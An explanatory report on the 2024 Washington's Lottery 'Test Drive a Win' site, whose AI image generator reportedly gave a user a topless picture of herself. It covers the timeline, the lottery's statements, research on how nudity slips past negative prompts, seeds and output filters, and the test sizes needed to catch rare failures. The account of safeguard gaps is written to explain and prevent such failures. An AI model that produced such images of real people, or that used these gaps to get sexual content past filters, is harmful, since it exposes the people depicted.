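# Washington's Lottery and the "Test Drive a Win" AI image incident of 2024

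## What was "Test Drive a Win", who built it and how was it checked?

"Test Drive a Win" was a promotional website that Washington's Lottery, the lottery of Washington State, ran in the spring of 2024. Visitors gave it a photo of their face, and an AI system returned a picture of them on a holiday that a lottery win might pay for. The lottery took the site down on 2 April 2024, about a month after launch, because a user had reported getting a picture of herself topless. Nobody has authenticated the picture, and neither the lottery nor its suppliers named the AI model the site used or published a cause.

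### The lottery and its Department of Imagination

Washington's Lottery is a state agency, founded in 1982, that sells gambling products, mostly scratch tickets but also draw games such as Powerball. According to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Comprehensive Financial Report* (2024), it sold about $1.03 billion of tickets in the year to June 2024. Of that, $636 million went to players as prizes and $190 million to a state account for scholarships and early learning. Ticket sales also pay for the agency's marketing.

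The lottery has to sell more tickets, but as an arm of the state it has to do so without pushing anyone to gamble too much. Washington's Lottery's *Request for Proposal RFP#012 Marketing and Advertising Services* (2019), a call for bids from advertising agencies, covers both aims. More than half the state did not play, the regular players were getting older, and the lottery wanted younger ones. It described the tone of its advertising as "funny but Government funny". The advertising also had to be "in good taste", could not mislead players by promising riches or "a drastic life change", and had to show Washingtonians in a positive light.

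The lottery got around the problem by advertising the daydream of winning instead of single games. The theme was "Department of Imagination", and The Drum's *Washington's Lottery* describes television spots set inside this fictional department, which makes players' fantasies real. Cole & Weber, a Seattle agency, made the spots. MediaPost's *Washington Lottery Awards Cole & Weber United $75 Million AOR Contract* reports that the agency at one point won a six-year contract for the lottery's account. By 2019 the lottery was telling bidders that imagining a win was what people loved about playing.

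If the daydream is the product, Test Drive a Win was an obvious next advertisement, because it drew the daydream with the customer in it. The site belonged to a larger campaign that used generative AI throughout. Lotto Life's *See yourself running with bulls or chilling with giraffes*, a lottery blog post, mentions television commercials with people travelling the globe and social media films about groups of friends on trips. Orosa's *Washington Lottery's AI Website Creates Topless Photo of a User* adds billboards.

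Sources differ slightly on when "Test Drive a Win" began. PetaPixel's *Washington's Lottery Shuts Down AI App After It Generated Topless Photo*, citing the trade magazine Ad Age, puts the launch in early March. The lottery said in a statement, which Fox News carried on 3 April, that the campaign had started "more than a month ago". Both can be true if the site opened in the first day or two of March, or if the television advertising started before the site. Either way, the site had been up for about four weeks by 30 March, the day of the visit that led to the complaint.

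### From dart to picture

MyNorthwest's *Washington's Lottery forced to pull site after creating AI porn* (2024) gives the fullest description of the site. It is the written version of a report by the Seattle radio host Jason Rantz, who had spoken to the user. A visitor opened the site on a phone and threw a virtual dart at a dartboard of dream holidays, and the scene depended on where the dart landed. The visitor then uploaded a headshot or took one on the spot, and the site returned a picture of them in that scene. The picture the user gave Rantz had the lottery's logo in the bottom right corner. MyNorthwest calls it "one of the AI photos", so the site may have returned several at a time.

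Accounts differ on who chose the scene. Gizmodo (2024) also describes the dartboard, but Lotto Life invited its readers to "pick anywhere on Earth", and according to PetaPixel the user asked the site for a picture of herself swimming with sharks. The difference matters because if visitors could type whatever they liked, the developers would have had to guard against every possible request, including malicious ones. With a fixed board, they had only a limited number of scenes to worry about. Most likely the visitor supplied only a face, since no account mentions a box for typing and "anywhere on Earth" reads like advertising copy.

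### How a site like this makes its pictures

Nobody has described in detail how Test Drive a Win worked technically, so the description below covers how similar sites usually worked in 2024.

An image generator is an AI system that makes a new picture from a text description, sometimes with a reference photo. Most image generators at the time were diffusion models. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to a very large collection of captioned pictures and having the model estimate the noise. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, often over a few dozen steps, while the text description steers each step towards pictures that fit the words. The starting noise normally changes from one run to the next, so the same description gives a different picture each time. Developers can therefore check samples before launch, but not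 the pictures that visitors will get.

The description has to come from somewhere. If the visitor only throws a dart, the developers must have prepared the words for each scene in advance, and a description of this kind is called a prompt template. For the shark holiday it might have run something like "a smiling person in a wetsuit swimming among reef sharks, holiday photograph". (That wording is invented. The real templates, if there were any, are not public.)

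Face personalisation is any method that gives a generated figure the face from an uploaded photo. One way is to generate a picture of a stranger and swap the face afterwards. Another is to turn the photo into a numerical summary of the face and feed that to the generator with the text, so that the face influences the picture while it forms. MyNorthwest wrote that the AI "superimposes" the visitor on the scene. Ars Technica's *After AI-generated porn report, Washington Lottery pulls down interactive web app* (2024) described a headshot "integrated into" it. Both are ordinary journalists' verbs and aren't evidence of a particular method. With either method, if a visitor uploads only a headshot, the generator makes up everything below the neck, including the clothes.

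The output filter comes last. It is a separate program that inspects each finished picture and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Typically, it scores the picture for content such as nudity and withholds it if the score is above a threshold the developers chose. Ars Technica pointed out that well-known generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E had filters against sexual and violent images. The lottery has never said whether Test Drive a Win had an output filter.

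### Who built it

The lottery was the deployer, offering the system to the public under its own name. The advertising agency VML Seattle created the campaign. The vendor, which supplied the AI platform, was probably Secret Level, a studio that makes films and advertisements with AI.

VML's involvement is well supported. PetaPixel, again citing Ad Age, names the agency, as do Lotto Life and Orosa. Other records suggest a longer relationship. In *Washington's Lottery*, the production company We Are Royale credits "Wunderman Thompson / VML" with the idea for another lottery promotion, a fortune-telling machine with an ice hockey theme. Washington's Lottery's *Lottery Commission Meeting Minutes* (2025) list a VML representative at a February 2025 meeting, ten months after the shutdown, so the two organisations were evidently still in touch.

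The evidence for Secret Level is weaker. Only Lotto Life names the studio as the source of the site's "special AI platform", and the blog is not very careful. Its author seems to think the Department of Imagination is a real organisation that the lottery had "worked with". However, most of the post's photos are credited to the lottery, which suggests that the author had the campaign's press material, the usual source of supplier credits. Secret Level's *2024 Year in Review* (2025), on what appears to be the studio's own website, lists a "Washington Lottery TV spot with AI-driven content and mobile engagement" among the year's projects. That is good evidence that the studio worked on the campaign. "Mobile engagement" could well mean Test Drive a Win, but the studio does not name the site or claim to have built the generator.

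Even if Secret Level did supply the platform, another company may have made its image generator, since a production studio is more likely to build on an existing model than to train its own. In that case, a fourth company's product generated the pictures, and nobody has named that company. Marcus Thomas, another lottery vendor, was probably not involved. It took over the lottery's regular mobile app in March 2024, but that app was a separate product, easily confused with Test Drive a Win because much of the press called that an "app" too.

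No source establishes whose component failed. The fault could have been in the generator, a prompt template, the face personalisation or an output filter, and a different company may have been responsible for each.

The lottery's 2019 call for bids suggests how it expected to supervise work like this. It offered a four-year contract, with possible extensions, starting around the middle of 2020, which would have covered the spring of 2024. It is unconfirmed whether VML held that contract or whether Test Drive a Win fell under it. The terms required the agency to get Washington's Lottery's written approval before producing any advertisement and to follow the approved script, storyboard or layout. The agency also had to name every subcontractor in its cost estimates, so the lottery would have known who its vendor was if those terms applied.

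But terms like these suit an advertisement that is finished before the public sees it, because an official can review a storyboard and sign it. An image generator makes its pictures after the approval, one visitor at a time, so the official can approve at best a description of what they should look like. The same document does require tests for new software on the lottery's website, chiefly fuzz testing, in which testers feed a program malformed or random input to see whether it breaks. Fuzz testing is a sensible way to find crashes and security holes, but a site could pass it and still show a visitor a nude picture.

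### What the lottery checked before launch

The lottery described its preparations in two statements. It told several news outlets that it had "worked closely with the developers of the AI platform to establish strict parameters" for the images. It told Rantz that before launch it had agreed to "a comprehensive set of rules", one of which was that people in the images "be fully clothed". That is the only rule it ever made public, and it never explained what the "parameters" were technically.

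Ars Technica asked the lottery's spokesperson which AI models and outside vendors might have been involved in the site, and what safeguards were meant to prevent a picture like the one in the complaint. The spokesperson did not respond to those questions.

Without those answers it is hard to know what "strict parameters" meant, because the phrase could cover a rule, a setting or a test. A rule is a sentence that people agree on, such as "people in images must be fully clothed". A setting is how the software applies the rule, and somebody has to decide, for example, whether a swimsuit counts as fully clothed. The dartboard offered a swim with sharks and the publicity pictures included a water slide, so the question should have come up. A developer might write "wetsuit" into the prompt template, give the generator a list of things to avoid, or lower the threshold of an output filter, and each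 of these would allow different images. A test means running the finished site many times, with different faces and every scene on the board, and looking at the results, which is the only way to show whether the settings enforce the rule.

The rule is the best documented of these, although only in the lottery's summary, since the full set has never appeared in public. The evidence for the settings is a reference to "built-in parameters set by the developers" in the statement to Rantz, and a later remark that the developers had rechecked them after the complaint. The software therefore probably had such settings, but they could have been anything from a few words in a template to a full output filter.

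The lottery never said whether it had tested the site's output before launch. It did say that the site had made thousands of images "that all fall within the prescribed guidelines", but these were made for the public after launch, and the lottery did not explain how it knew they complied. Someone may have looked through all of them, or the lottery may have received no complaints until then. The lottery also told Rantz that it had not seen the picture in the complaint, which would be odd if its staff were reviewing everything the site produced.

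## What happened, and how did the lottery respond?

### From the visit to the shutdown

On Saturday 30 March 2024, the user opened Test Drive a Win, landed on a "swim with the sharks" holiday and took a photo of her face with the site's camera option. According to MyNorthwest, one of the resulting pictures showed a smiling likeness of her sitting topless on a bed, in what looked like a bedroom inside an aquarium. She was afraid that the picture might get out and that the same thing might happen to another visitor. She told a friend, who knew someone at the lottery.

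The lottery probably found out that way, though nobody there has confirmed it. The connection isn't very surprising, since the user lived in a suburb of Olympia, where the lottery has its headquarters. On the evening of Tuesday 2 April, the lottery said it had heard "earlier this week", so it most likely heard on Monday, or on Easter Sunday at the earliest. It had the developers check the platform's parameters at once and was, in its own words, "comfortable with the settings", and the site stayed online.

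On Tuesday 2 April, Rantz, who hosts a conservative talk show on the radio station KTTH, asked the lottery about the picture. The lottery took the site down about three hours later. His article was online by 7:38 that evening, when he added a second statement from the lottery.

By Wednesday the story was national. Sorace (2024) covered it for Fox News in *Washington's Lottery takes down mobile site after woman complained*, and technology sites and the advertising press followed over the next few days. Anyone who tried the site on Thursday got a message that the app was "currently unavailable", and there is no report that it reopened. The dates of these reports show that the episode took place at the end of March and the beginning of April, not in mid-2024 as some later accounts have it.

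### Three statements in two days

The lottery gave the press three different statements between Tuesday and Thursday, and its explanation shifted from one to the next.

Rantz got the lottery's first statement on Tuesday, when the site went down. The lottery told him that a single user had "purportedly" received a picture outside the developers' parameters, and it cited its pre-launch rule about clothing. It admitted that it had not seen the picture and said it had closed the site "out of an abundance of caution". It did not say when it had first heard of the problem, and Rantz complained in his article about this and about the spokesperson not explaining why the site had stayed up until he asked. The lottery also referred to "the image that the AI provided to this user" without the word "purportedly", but this was probably loose drafting rather than a confession.

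The second statement, on Tuesday night, is the most informative of the three. The lottery conceded that it had known for some time, that the developers had checked the parameters, and that it had closed the site only "after further internal discussions today". But it did not describe the check. The developers may have run the shark scene again with different faces, searched for the picture itself, or only read through a list of settings, and these checks would provide very different levels of assurance. The lottery added that it did not want "something like this purported event to happen again", which is a little confused because "purported" leaves open whether the event happened, while "again" assumes that it did.

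The lottery sent its third statement to Fox News on Wednesday and emailed the same text to Gizmodo on Thursday. It stressed that it had worked with the developers on "strict parameters" and that the site had made "thousands" of acceptable pictures. It gave a new reason for the shutdown, that "one purported user is too many". It no longer mentioned that it had not seen the picture, and it left out the developers' check. Someone who read only this statement would reasonably assume that the lottery had closed the site as soon as it heard about the picture.

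Many people read only the third statement. An early version of Sorace's article, which another news site reposted as *Washington's Lottery takes down mobile site after woman complained*, quoted the second statement and noted that the lottery had not yet answered Fox. The updated article replaced that passage with the third statement and no longer mentioned the developers' check. Gizmodo, PetaPixel and Orosa also carried only the third statement, while Ars Technica quoted from all three. The lottery's fullest account of its own conduct appeared in the fewest articles, though this may not have been deliberate, because press offices usually settle on one text and send it to everybody.

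The lottery used "purported" or "purportedly" in every statement. That was reasonable on Tuesday, when it had not seen the picture and had only someone's word for it. It is harder to defend later in the week, because KTTH had by then published a censored version and the lottery could have asked the user or the station for the original. The lottery never told the press whether it had asked. The phrase "one purported user" is also strange, because it literally means that she may never have used the site.

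The hedge was probably a lawyer's or press officer's habit. It let the lottery act as if the complaint were true without accepting that it was. The lottery did not deny that the site had made the picture, and it did not apologise to the user in any published statement. The closest it came was the notice on the offline website, which began "We apologize" but was about the app being unavailable.

Gizmodo reported that the lottery did not confirm whether the complaint it had received came from this user. It was almost certainly hers, because the lottery consistently referred to a single user and had given Rantz its first statement in reply to a question about her.

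### Did the site make the picture?

Everything publicly known about the picture comes from the user, through Rantz. The other outlets took their quotations from his show or article, and none appears to have interviewed her separately, so all half a dozen articles rely on one witness. Small details also changed in the retelling. Sorace says the user chose the option to upload a photo, while Rantz says she took one on the spot.

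Her account includes a date, a scene and a method, and it fits what others reported about how the site worked. The lottery's logo in the corner is weak evidence on its own, because anyone with basic editing software can add one.

The scene is slightly better evidence. Ars Technica described fish floating through the air and undersea plants "sitting awkwardly behind the pillows", and Gizmodo said the fish looked like giant goldfish. Such errors were common in AI pictures in 2024, so an image generator very likely made this one, but the errors don't show which generator. The underwater setting does match the holiday the user said she had landed on, and a hoaxer trying to incriminate the lottery would more likely have put her in the sea with sharks.

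The order of events also supports her account. The lottery says it heard about the picture before Rantz got in touch. Someone inventing a story for the radio had no need to tell the lottery first, although a careful hoaxer might have done so to look credible.

However, Rantz wrote that KTTH "could not, of course, authenticate the image". No outlet reported a forensic examination of the original file. The coverage describes only one picture, though any others the site returned would have been useful for comparison. By 2024, other AI tools also made it easy to create a fake nude of a real person, a problem Gizmodo raised in the same article.

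The site's server logs, which record the requests it receives, could have settled much of this. Even a basic log might show whether somebody had asked for a shark holiday at the right time on 30 March. If the site also stored its pictures, the developers could have looked for this one. The lottery has published no logs and has never said whether the site kept any. It may not have had the picture, since a public agency has good privacy reasons to delete pictures of visitors' faces quickly.

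The site probably did make the picture. The main evidence is that one person gave a consistent account, and that the lottery never denied it even though it could question the developers. The shutdown is weak evidence, because an agency that must keep its advertising in good taste would probably close a promotional site over any plausible complaint of this kind, true or false, once a radio host was asking about it.

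### Did the lottery wait too long?

Rantz's complaint that the site stayed up until he asked about it is compatible with the lottery's answer that it had the settings checked at once and then discussed a shutdown. The lottery did not mention Rantz's inquiry when it referred to "further internal discussions", but the inquiry is the obvious subject of those discussions. The site had been up for a day or more before he inquired and came down three hours afterward, so his inquiry probably at least hurried the decision.

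Asking the developers was a sensible first step, since the lottery had only a report, possibly third-hand, about a picture that nobody on its staff had seen. But finding the settings in order was no reason to leave the site running, because if the report was accurate, the site had produced the picture with those same settings in place. A pause would also have done little harm. Nobody depended on Test Drive a Win, and the lottery could have reopened it a few days later if the complaint had turned out to be false. Rantz's complaint about the delay therefore had some merit, although the delay was probably only a day or two.

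He was also surprised that the lottery had closed the site. Ars Technica reported that he said on his show he had expected the staff to add a ban on nudity to the settings and keep the site running. But if the site already had a rule on clothing and nothing was wrong with its settings, the staff had no obvious setting left to change, which may be why the lottery abandoned the site.

The user was pleased that the site was gone and hoped someone would make any necessary adjustments. She also said that whoever was responsible should be fired, but there is no public record of anyone losing their job. She complained that "our tax dollars" had paid for the picture, which isn't quite right, because the marketing money comes from ticket sales. The agency's director, Joshua Johnston, later told its commissioners that the agency does not draw on the state's general fund. It is still public money, because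 spending on advertising reduces what the lottery can pass on to the state.

### Afterwards

The only known sources on the incident are some press commentary, a database entry and a few traces in the lottery's own records. There is no known public inquiry, lawsuit or technical account of the fault.

Commentators disagreed about how to classify the incident. Gizmodo and PetaPixel connected it with the spread of fake pornographic images of women, and Gizmodo mentioned the pictures of Taylor Swift that had circulated shortly before. Ars Technica compared it with failures in large organisations' products, such as a Facebook sticker generator that drew cartoon characters holding weapons and a New York City chatbot that gave wrong advice about the city's laws. The second comparison fits better, although the distinction may not be much comfort to the woman whose face is in the picture. People who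 make fake nudes of celebrities intend to make them, whereas nobody has alleged that anyone asked the lottery's site for this picture.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, lists the case as *Incident 662* and dates it 2 April 2024, the day of the shutdown and three days after the visit. The entry's automatic classification, based on a set of risk categories from MIT, is "exposure to toxic content", caused unintentionally by AI after deployment. "Exposure" seems a poor fit because it suggests that the harm lay in seeing something unpleasant. Much of the user's distress was about her own face being in the picture and who else might see it.

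The entry is useful for finding the case but adds no evidence beyond its two sources, Rantz's article and the one in Ars Technica. Its summary also refers to the site's "immediate shutdown", which contradicts the lottery's own account, quoted in both articles.

The *Notice of Public Meetings* (2024) from Washington's Lottery Commission, which governs the lottery, lists a meeting on 18 April 2024, sixteen days after the shutdown. This was a natural occasion for the commissioners to ask what had gone wrong, but the minutes are not readily available, so it is unknown whether they did.

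The commission's later public minutes do not mention the incident. In December 2024, the legal director, Kristi Weeks, reported no new lawsuits since October (*Washington's Lottery Commission Meeting Minutes*, 2024). She gave the same report the following February (*Washington's Lottery Commission Meeting Minutes*, 2025). Her reports cover only October 2024 to February 2025, so a claim could still have been filed in the first six months after the shutdown, when one was most likely. The February minutes mention AI once, where Weeks named it among the main themes of that year's state legislative session. She did not link it to anything the lottery had done.

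The shutdown does not seem to have damaged the lottery's relationship with VML. At the February meeting, with two VML employees present, the assistant director of marketing, Kathi Patnode, called the agency "our partner". She showed the commissioners the agency's recent advertisements with the goalkeeper of Seattle's ice hockey team and previewed a new campaign for the Mega Millions draw, "Welcome to the Megaverse". The lottery also kept the Department of Imagination theme. It had by then given the name to its Spokane office, and Patnode hinted at another brand campaign on the theme.

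The lottery kept using AI in its advertising. Stash Magazine's *Laundry Hangs Your Heart Out to Dry for Washington Lottery* describes two animated films about how ticket sales pay for education grants. The article is undated, but the films probably came after the shutdown. The studio Laundry made them through Wunderman Thompson, an agency that had merged into VML. Laundry's director, PJ Richardson, said most of the work was writing, editing and story, and that the animation was "an AI workflow".

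Richardson estimated that the AI got the pictures only about 70 per cent of the way to the final look. The team combined output from several tools within a single shot, and artists then cleaned it up and retouched it by hand. The lottery could approve the finished films in advance, and they don't use visitors' faces.

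## How could a generator told to keep people clothed produce a topless image?

Nobody has published a cause, so nobody outside the project can tell what went wrong with this picture. But a site like Test Drive a Win could produce a topless picture by accident in several ways, which are easiest to see by following one picture through a plausible version of the system. The visitor's dart lands on a scene, and the software looks up the prompt template for that scene. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, face personalisation adds the visitor's face, an output filter checks the result, and the software puts the lottery's logo in the corner. The real site may have lacked some of these steps or taken them in a different order.

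### The words for the scene

If the dart lands on the shark holiday, the visitor has typed nothing and the developers presumably wrote a harmless prompt, so nobody has asked for nudity. That lowers the risk of a nude image, but by less than one might expect.

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, collected 4,703 descriptions that real users had written for Stable Diffusion and generated ten pictures from each with no safety measures. Two automatic classifiers flagged 39 per cent of the pictures as inappropriate, a label that covered violence and hate as well as sex. For descriptions in the sexual category, the figure was 35 per cent. Yet a text checker rated only 1.5 per cent of the descriptions as toxic, so screening them for toxic language would have missed most of the inappropriate pictures.

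These rates don't show how often a lottery site would fail. The researchers found the descriptions by searching a picture library for 26 keywords and phrases about unpleasant subjects, so they expected many to produce inappropriate images. Some of the descriptions were probably also less innocent than the 1.5 per cent suggests, because a polite request for a nude isn't "toxic".

Much of the problem comes from the training pictures. Stable Diffusion learned what tends to appear alongside which words from about 2.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. Schramowski and colleagues looked up the 100 pictures in its training collection closest to the words "japanese body". About 90 per cent showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22 per cent across 50 countries. When they gave the model the same words, more than 75 per cent of the pictures it produced showed nudity, compared with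 an average of 35 per cent. The word "body" itself suggests nudity, but the model had also picked up the link from its training pictures.

A template for the shark holiday would probably mention swimming. Web pictures of women swimming mostly show swimwear, and when a model is already drawing a lot of bare skin, a small error is enough to leave out a bikini top. The bed in the reported picture may have come from a template about an underwater hotel, or the generator may have added it unasked. Either way, the bed would have made a topless figure more likely, because many web pictures of women on beds show them with few clothes on. The template isn't public, so this is guesswork.

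The best-known earlier case involved Lensa, a Prisma Labs app that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into fantasy portraits. *Avatars Gone Wild*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that users uploaded 10 to 20 photos and chose a gender, and that the terms of service disallowed nudes. In MIT Technology Review (2022), the reporter Melissa Heikkilä wrote that 16 of her 100 avatars were topless and another 14 had her in very skimpy clothes and sexualised poses, while her colleagues got astronauts and warriors. When she told the app she was male, her avatars were clothed and looked more like her.

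Heikkilä thought the app probably used different prompts for men. If so, the developers' prompt templates were partly to blame, along with the training pictures. One reporter's test can't show how often this happened, but in her case changing the gender setting was apparently enough to produce clothed images.

Developers can also remove sexual pictures before they train a model. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, F-Lite, which was trained on 80 million pictures labelled safe for work. The researchers gave F-Lite and a recent version of Stable Diffusion plain descriptions of people, such as "a woman with narrow lips", and 60 social media users rated 1,200 of the pictures. Raters put 22 per cent in the upper half of a six-point scale for nudity or sexualisation, with no significant difference between the two models.

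That 22 per cent includes pictures that were only suggestive. Neutral descriptions of women scored lower than most others, while descriptions with supposedly ugly traits scored higher, so a bland holiday template would have been at the safer end of this study. Still, the study is good evidence that a "safe" training set does not guarantee safe pictures, perhaps because the labels were unreliable.

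### The starting noise

Developers usually set the generator's starting noise with a number called a seed. The same seed, words and settings normally give the same picture. A public site would normally pick a new seed for every visitor, so a template that has worked a hundred times can still fail on the next run. Ars Technica noted that, shortly before the lottery incident, a Microsoft engineer had alleged that the company's Copilot image tool was "randomly" creating violent and sexual pictures.

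*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the seed matters. The researchers tested nine published methods for suppressing nudity in Stable Diffusion, running 200 prompts once through each method with a fixed seed. They then reran each prompt that had not produced nudity with 20 other seeds. Nudity appeared in 1 to 55 per cent of the new pictures, depending on the method. The method with the 1 per cent rate also had the worst picture quality of the group.

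The prompts came from a nudity benchmark, so a prompt for a shark holiday should fail much less often. With one of the methods, 14 per cent of pictures failed in the single-seed test and 12.75 per cent in the 20-seed test. One picture per prompt was therefore enough to estimate the failure rate for the whole set, but it was a poor way to tell whether any particular prompt was safe. That limit matters more for a site with a fixed board of scenes, because a developer who looks at one good shark picture is judging the safety of a particular prompt.

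### The instruction to keep people clothed

The simplest way to apply the lottery's "fully clothed" rule is to put it into words, either in the template or in a negative prompt, a second description that lists things to avoid.

A little arithmetic explains why neither is a ban. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the half-finished picture twice, once with the description and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

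estimate = E(no words) + s × [E(description) − E(no words)]

Here E is the model's estimate of the noise and s is a strength that the developers choose, typically somewhere up to 20. With a negative prompt, the list of things to avoid takes the place of the empty description:

estimate = E(avoid) + s × [E(description) − E(avoid)]

When s is greater than 1, each step pushes the picture towards the description and away from the list. A picture that starts out close to nudity may still end up showing it if the push is too weak or comes too late. No step checks whether the figure is clothed.

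Schramowski and colleagues tried a negative prompt on their 4,703 descriptions. It reduced the share of inappropriate images from 39 to 18 per cent overall, and from 35 to 12 per cent in the sexual category. Their own method, which steers the picture away from unwanted content more selectively, reduced the sexual category to 6 per cent at its strongest setting, though some of the remaining images were probably flagged wrongly. They found that a medium setting tended to put a nude figure in a bikini, while stronger settings added more clothing, such as a dress. A developer could reasonably have called the medium setting a success, even though most people wouldn't describe someone in a bikini as "fully clothed".

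Writing the ban into the ordinary description can even backfire. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* that negatively phrased prompts can trigger harmful pictures even without ill intent. A plausible reason is that "no nudity" still contains the word "nudity". Rantz's idea of adding a line about "no breasts" to the site's guidelines might therefore have made topless images more likely, depending on where the developers put it.

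Retraining the model works better than steering it, but some exposed body parts still appear. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports a test on the same 4,703 descriptions, which were chosen to cause trouble. A detector counted 646 exposed body parts in the original Stable Diffusion's pictures and 15 in the retrained version's, compared with between 18 and 23 for recent earlier methods.

Other parts of a system may work against an instruction to keep people clothed. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores pictures roughly as people would, to tune a generator or pick the best of several pictures. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started from harmless descriptions, such as a woman holding a cellphone, and adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the score. With PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures,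 the share of pictures that a classifier marked as unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

The classifier also counted its "low" grade as unsafe, so many of these pictures may have been fairly mild. Adjusting the noise directly also uses the score more aggressively than picking the highest-scoring image from a handful. It is unknown whether the lottery's vendor used a reward model. But anyone making an advertisement wants attractive pictures, and a generator tuned to produce them may show more skin than its developers intended.

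### Adding the visitor's face

Face personalisation is the step that makes an unsuitable generated picture show a real person. The main methods either paste the person's face onto a finished picture or use it to guide the generator.

A pasting program starts from a finished picture of an invented person. It finds the face, reshapes the visitor's face to match its angle and expression, and blends the edges and skin tone. It normally changes only a small area around the face. If the invented person is topless, the program will return a topless picture of the visitor even when it works correctly.

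If a numerical summary of the face guides the generator instead, the generator draws the face and body together. This usually looks more natural, but the photo can then influence the rest of the picture. The summary may carry information about sex, age or ethnicity, and the generator may draw the body and clothes it associates with such a person. A template that worked well with a man's photo could therefore give different results with a woman's, much as Lensa did when Heikkilä changed the gender setting.

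A slower method adjusts the generator itself to one person, using several photos. Lensa asked for 10 to 20 photos, which suggests that it worked this way. Test Drive a Win took a single headshot from a visitor who was waiting on their phone, so it probably used one of the quicker methods.

A headshot shows almost nothing below the neck, so the clothes in the result come from the template, the training pictures and chance, regardless of what the user was wearing. The picture could have gone wrong even with an ordinary upload.

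### The filter and the logo

An output filter is the only step in this system that checks the finished picture, so it should catch whatever the earlier steps let through. The site may not have had one, or the filter may have missed this picture.

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports a test of a nudity detector, the kind of program an output filter could use. The detector was only 68 to 73 per cent accurate overall on pictures the researchers had chosen because the nudity was easy to see. It still missed about 12 per cent on simpler generated pictures.

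What a filter blocks also depends on what its developers set it to detect. For their sexual content check, Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, a definition that, taken literally, would allow a topless photo. The lottery's developers also had a commercial reason to be lenient. Pictures of swimming and water slides show a lot of skin, so a strict filter would have blocked many harmless holiday pictures and left visitors without an image.

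A filter that works most of the time still makes failures much rarer. Suppose the generator drew a topless figure once in 1,000 pictures (an invented rate) and the filter missed 12 per cent of them. About one picture in 8,000 would get through, assuming the filter works at least as well on unusual pictures as on ordinary ones. The lottery said the site had made "thousands" of pictures, so a single topless one would fit a rate like that. At Lensa's rate of 16 in 100, hundreds of visitors would have had topless pictures, and more of them would surely have complained. The site therefore probably had some protection that worked, even if it was only a set of bland templates.

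A safeguard can also cover one part of a product and miss another. The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) describes a journalist's test that August of Grok Imagine, a picture and video tool from Elon Musk's company xAI. She asked for pictures of Swift celebrating at a music festival, chose one in which Swift was dressed, and turned it into a video with a preset called "spicy". On her first attempt, the video showed Swift topless. But when she asked the picture generator directly for nudes, it returned blank squares. Other videos made with the same preset were only suggestive, so chance played a part too.

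The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* (2025) exaggerated by putting "no prompt needed" in its headline, because the journalist had typed a description and picked a preset that was meant to be provocative. That makes the case a poor match for a family-friendly lottery site. The comparison is still useful because a preset, like a prompt template, adds content that the user never typed. Blocking users' requests for nudity did not affect what the preset added.

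The lottery's logo is added last. Ordinary software can stamp it on every picture without examining the picture, so a topless image that got past the filter would carry the logo too.

### Why the settings could look fine

After the complaint, the developers checked the site's parameters and the lottery was "comfortable with the settings". The picture could still be real. The developers could have found a harmless template, a negative prompt that listed nudity and a filter running at the agreed threshold, all working as designed. Such settings make a topless picture unlikely but not impossible.

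Running the shark scene again might not have helped either. Each new run would have started from different noise, and if failures were rare, the developers would have kept seeing clothed swimmers. To reproduce the picture, they would have needed the original seed, the user's photo and the same version of the software, and many sites don't keep all of these.

Another, less flattering possibility is that nobody had planned for an output filter, or that nobody had tested the shark template with a woman's photo. In either case, a check that only compared the settings with the plan would have found nothing wrong.

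## What checks does a public image generator in a promotion need?

The lottery's main defence, which Fox News carried, was that the site had made thousands of acceptable images and only one user had reported a bad one. That may well be true, but it would also be true of many sites that nobody had tested properly, because a failure this rare seldom shows up in an ordinary-sized test.

### How many test pictures are enough?

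Suppose the site made 5,000 pictures for the public and that, on average, one picture in 5,000 is topless. (Both numbers are illustrative, since the lottery never gave an exact total.) If the developers generate n pictures before launch, and each has the same small chance p of being bad, their chance of seeing at least one bad picture is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1/5,000 and n = 500, the developers would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a topless picture in testing. They would probably find none and launch the site, which would then have a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one visitor a topless picture in its first 5,000. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching the problem before launch, they would need about 15,000 test pictures, three times as many as the public makes in this example.

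A generator can also pass a test and still produce bad pictures later. If all 500 test pictures are fine, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, or 30 bad pictures in 5,000. At any higher rate, the chance of getting 500 fine pictures would be less than 5 per cent. This estimate comes from the statistical rule of three, which puts the highest plausible failure rate after n clean results at roughly 3/n.

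| Test pictures | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 1 in 5,000 | Highest plausible rate if the test is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 30 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 63% | 3 in 5,000 |
| 15,000 | 95% | 1 in 5,000 |

A test of 15,000 pictures is feasible, even for an advertisement. One person spending two seconds on each picture would finish in a little over eight hours.

Developers can also test far fewer pictures if they guess correctly which scenes are likely to fail. If the board has 20 equally popular scenes and every failure comes from one of them, the failure rate for that scene is 1 in 250, and about 750 pictures of it give the same 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. A swim with sharks is a more obvious candidate than a giraffe safari. The test faces would have to vary too, in case the failures depend on who is in the photo.

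Complaints after launch are a poor substitute for testing because they show only the minimum number of bad pictures. A visitor who gets a topless picture of herself may close the page, and many people would not want to send such a picture to a state agency. The user in this incident told a friend who happened to know someone at the lottery. If only one in five affected visitors spoke up (another invented figure), a single complaint would suggest about five bad pictures.

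### What each control catches and costs

The surest way to keep people clothed in the images is to prepare the bodies in advance. The developers could make pictures of clothed people in each scene, have the lottery approve every one, and let the software change only the face. The face may still come out badly, but the clothing will stay as approved.

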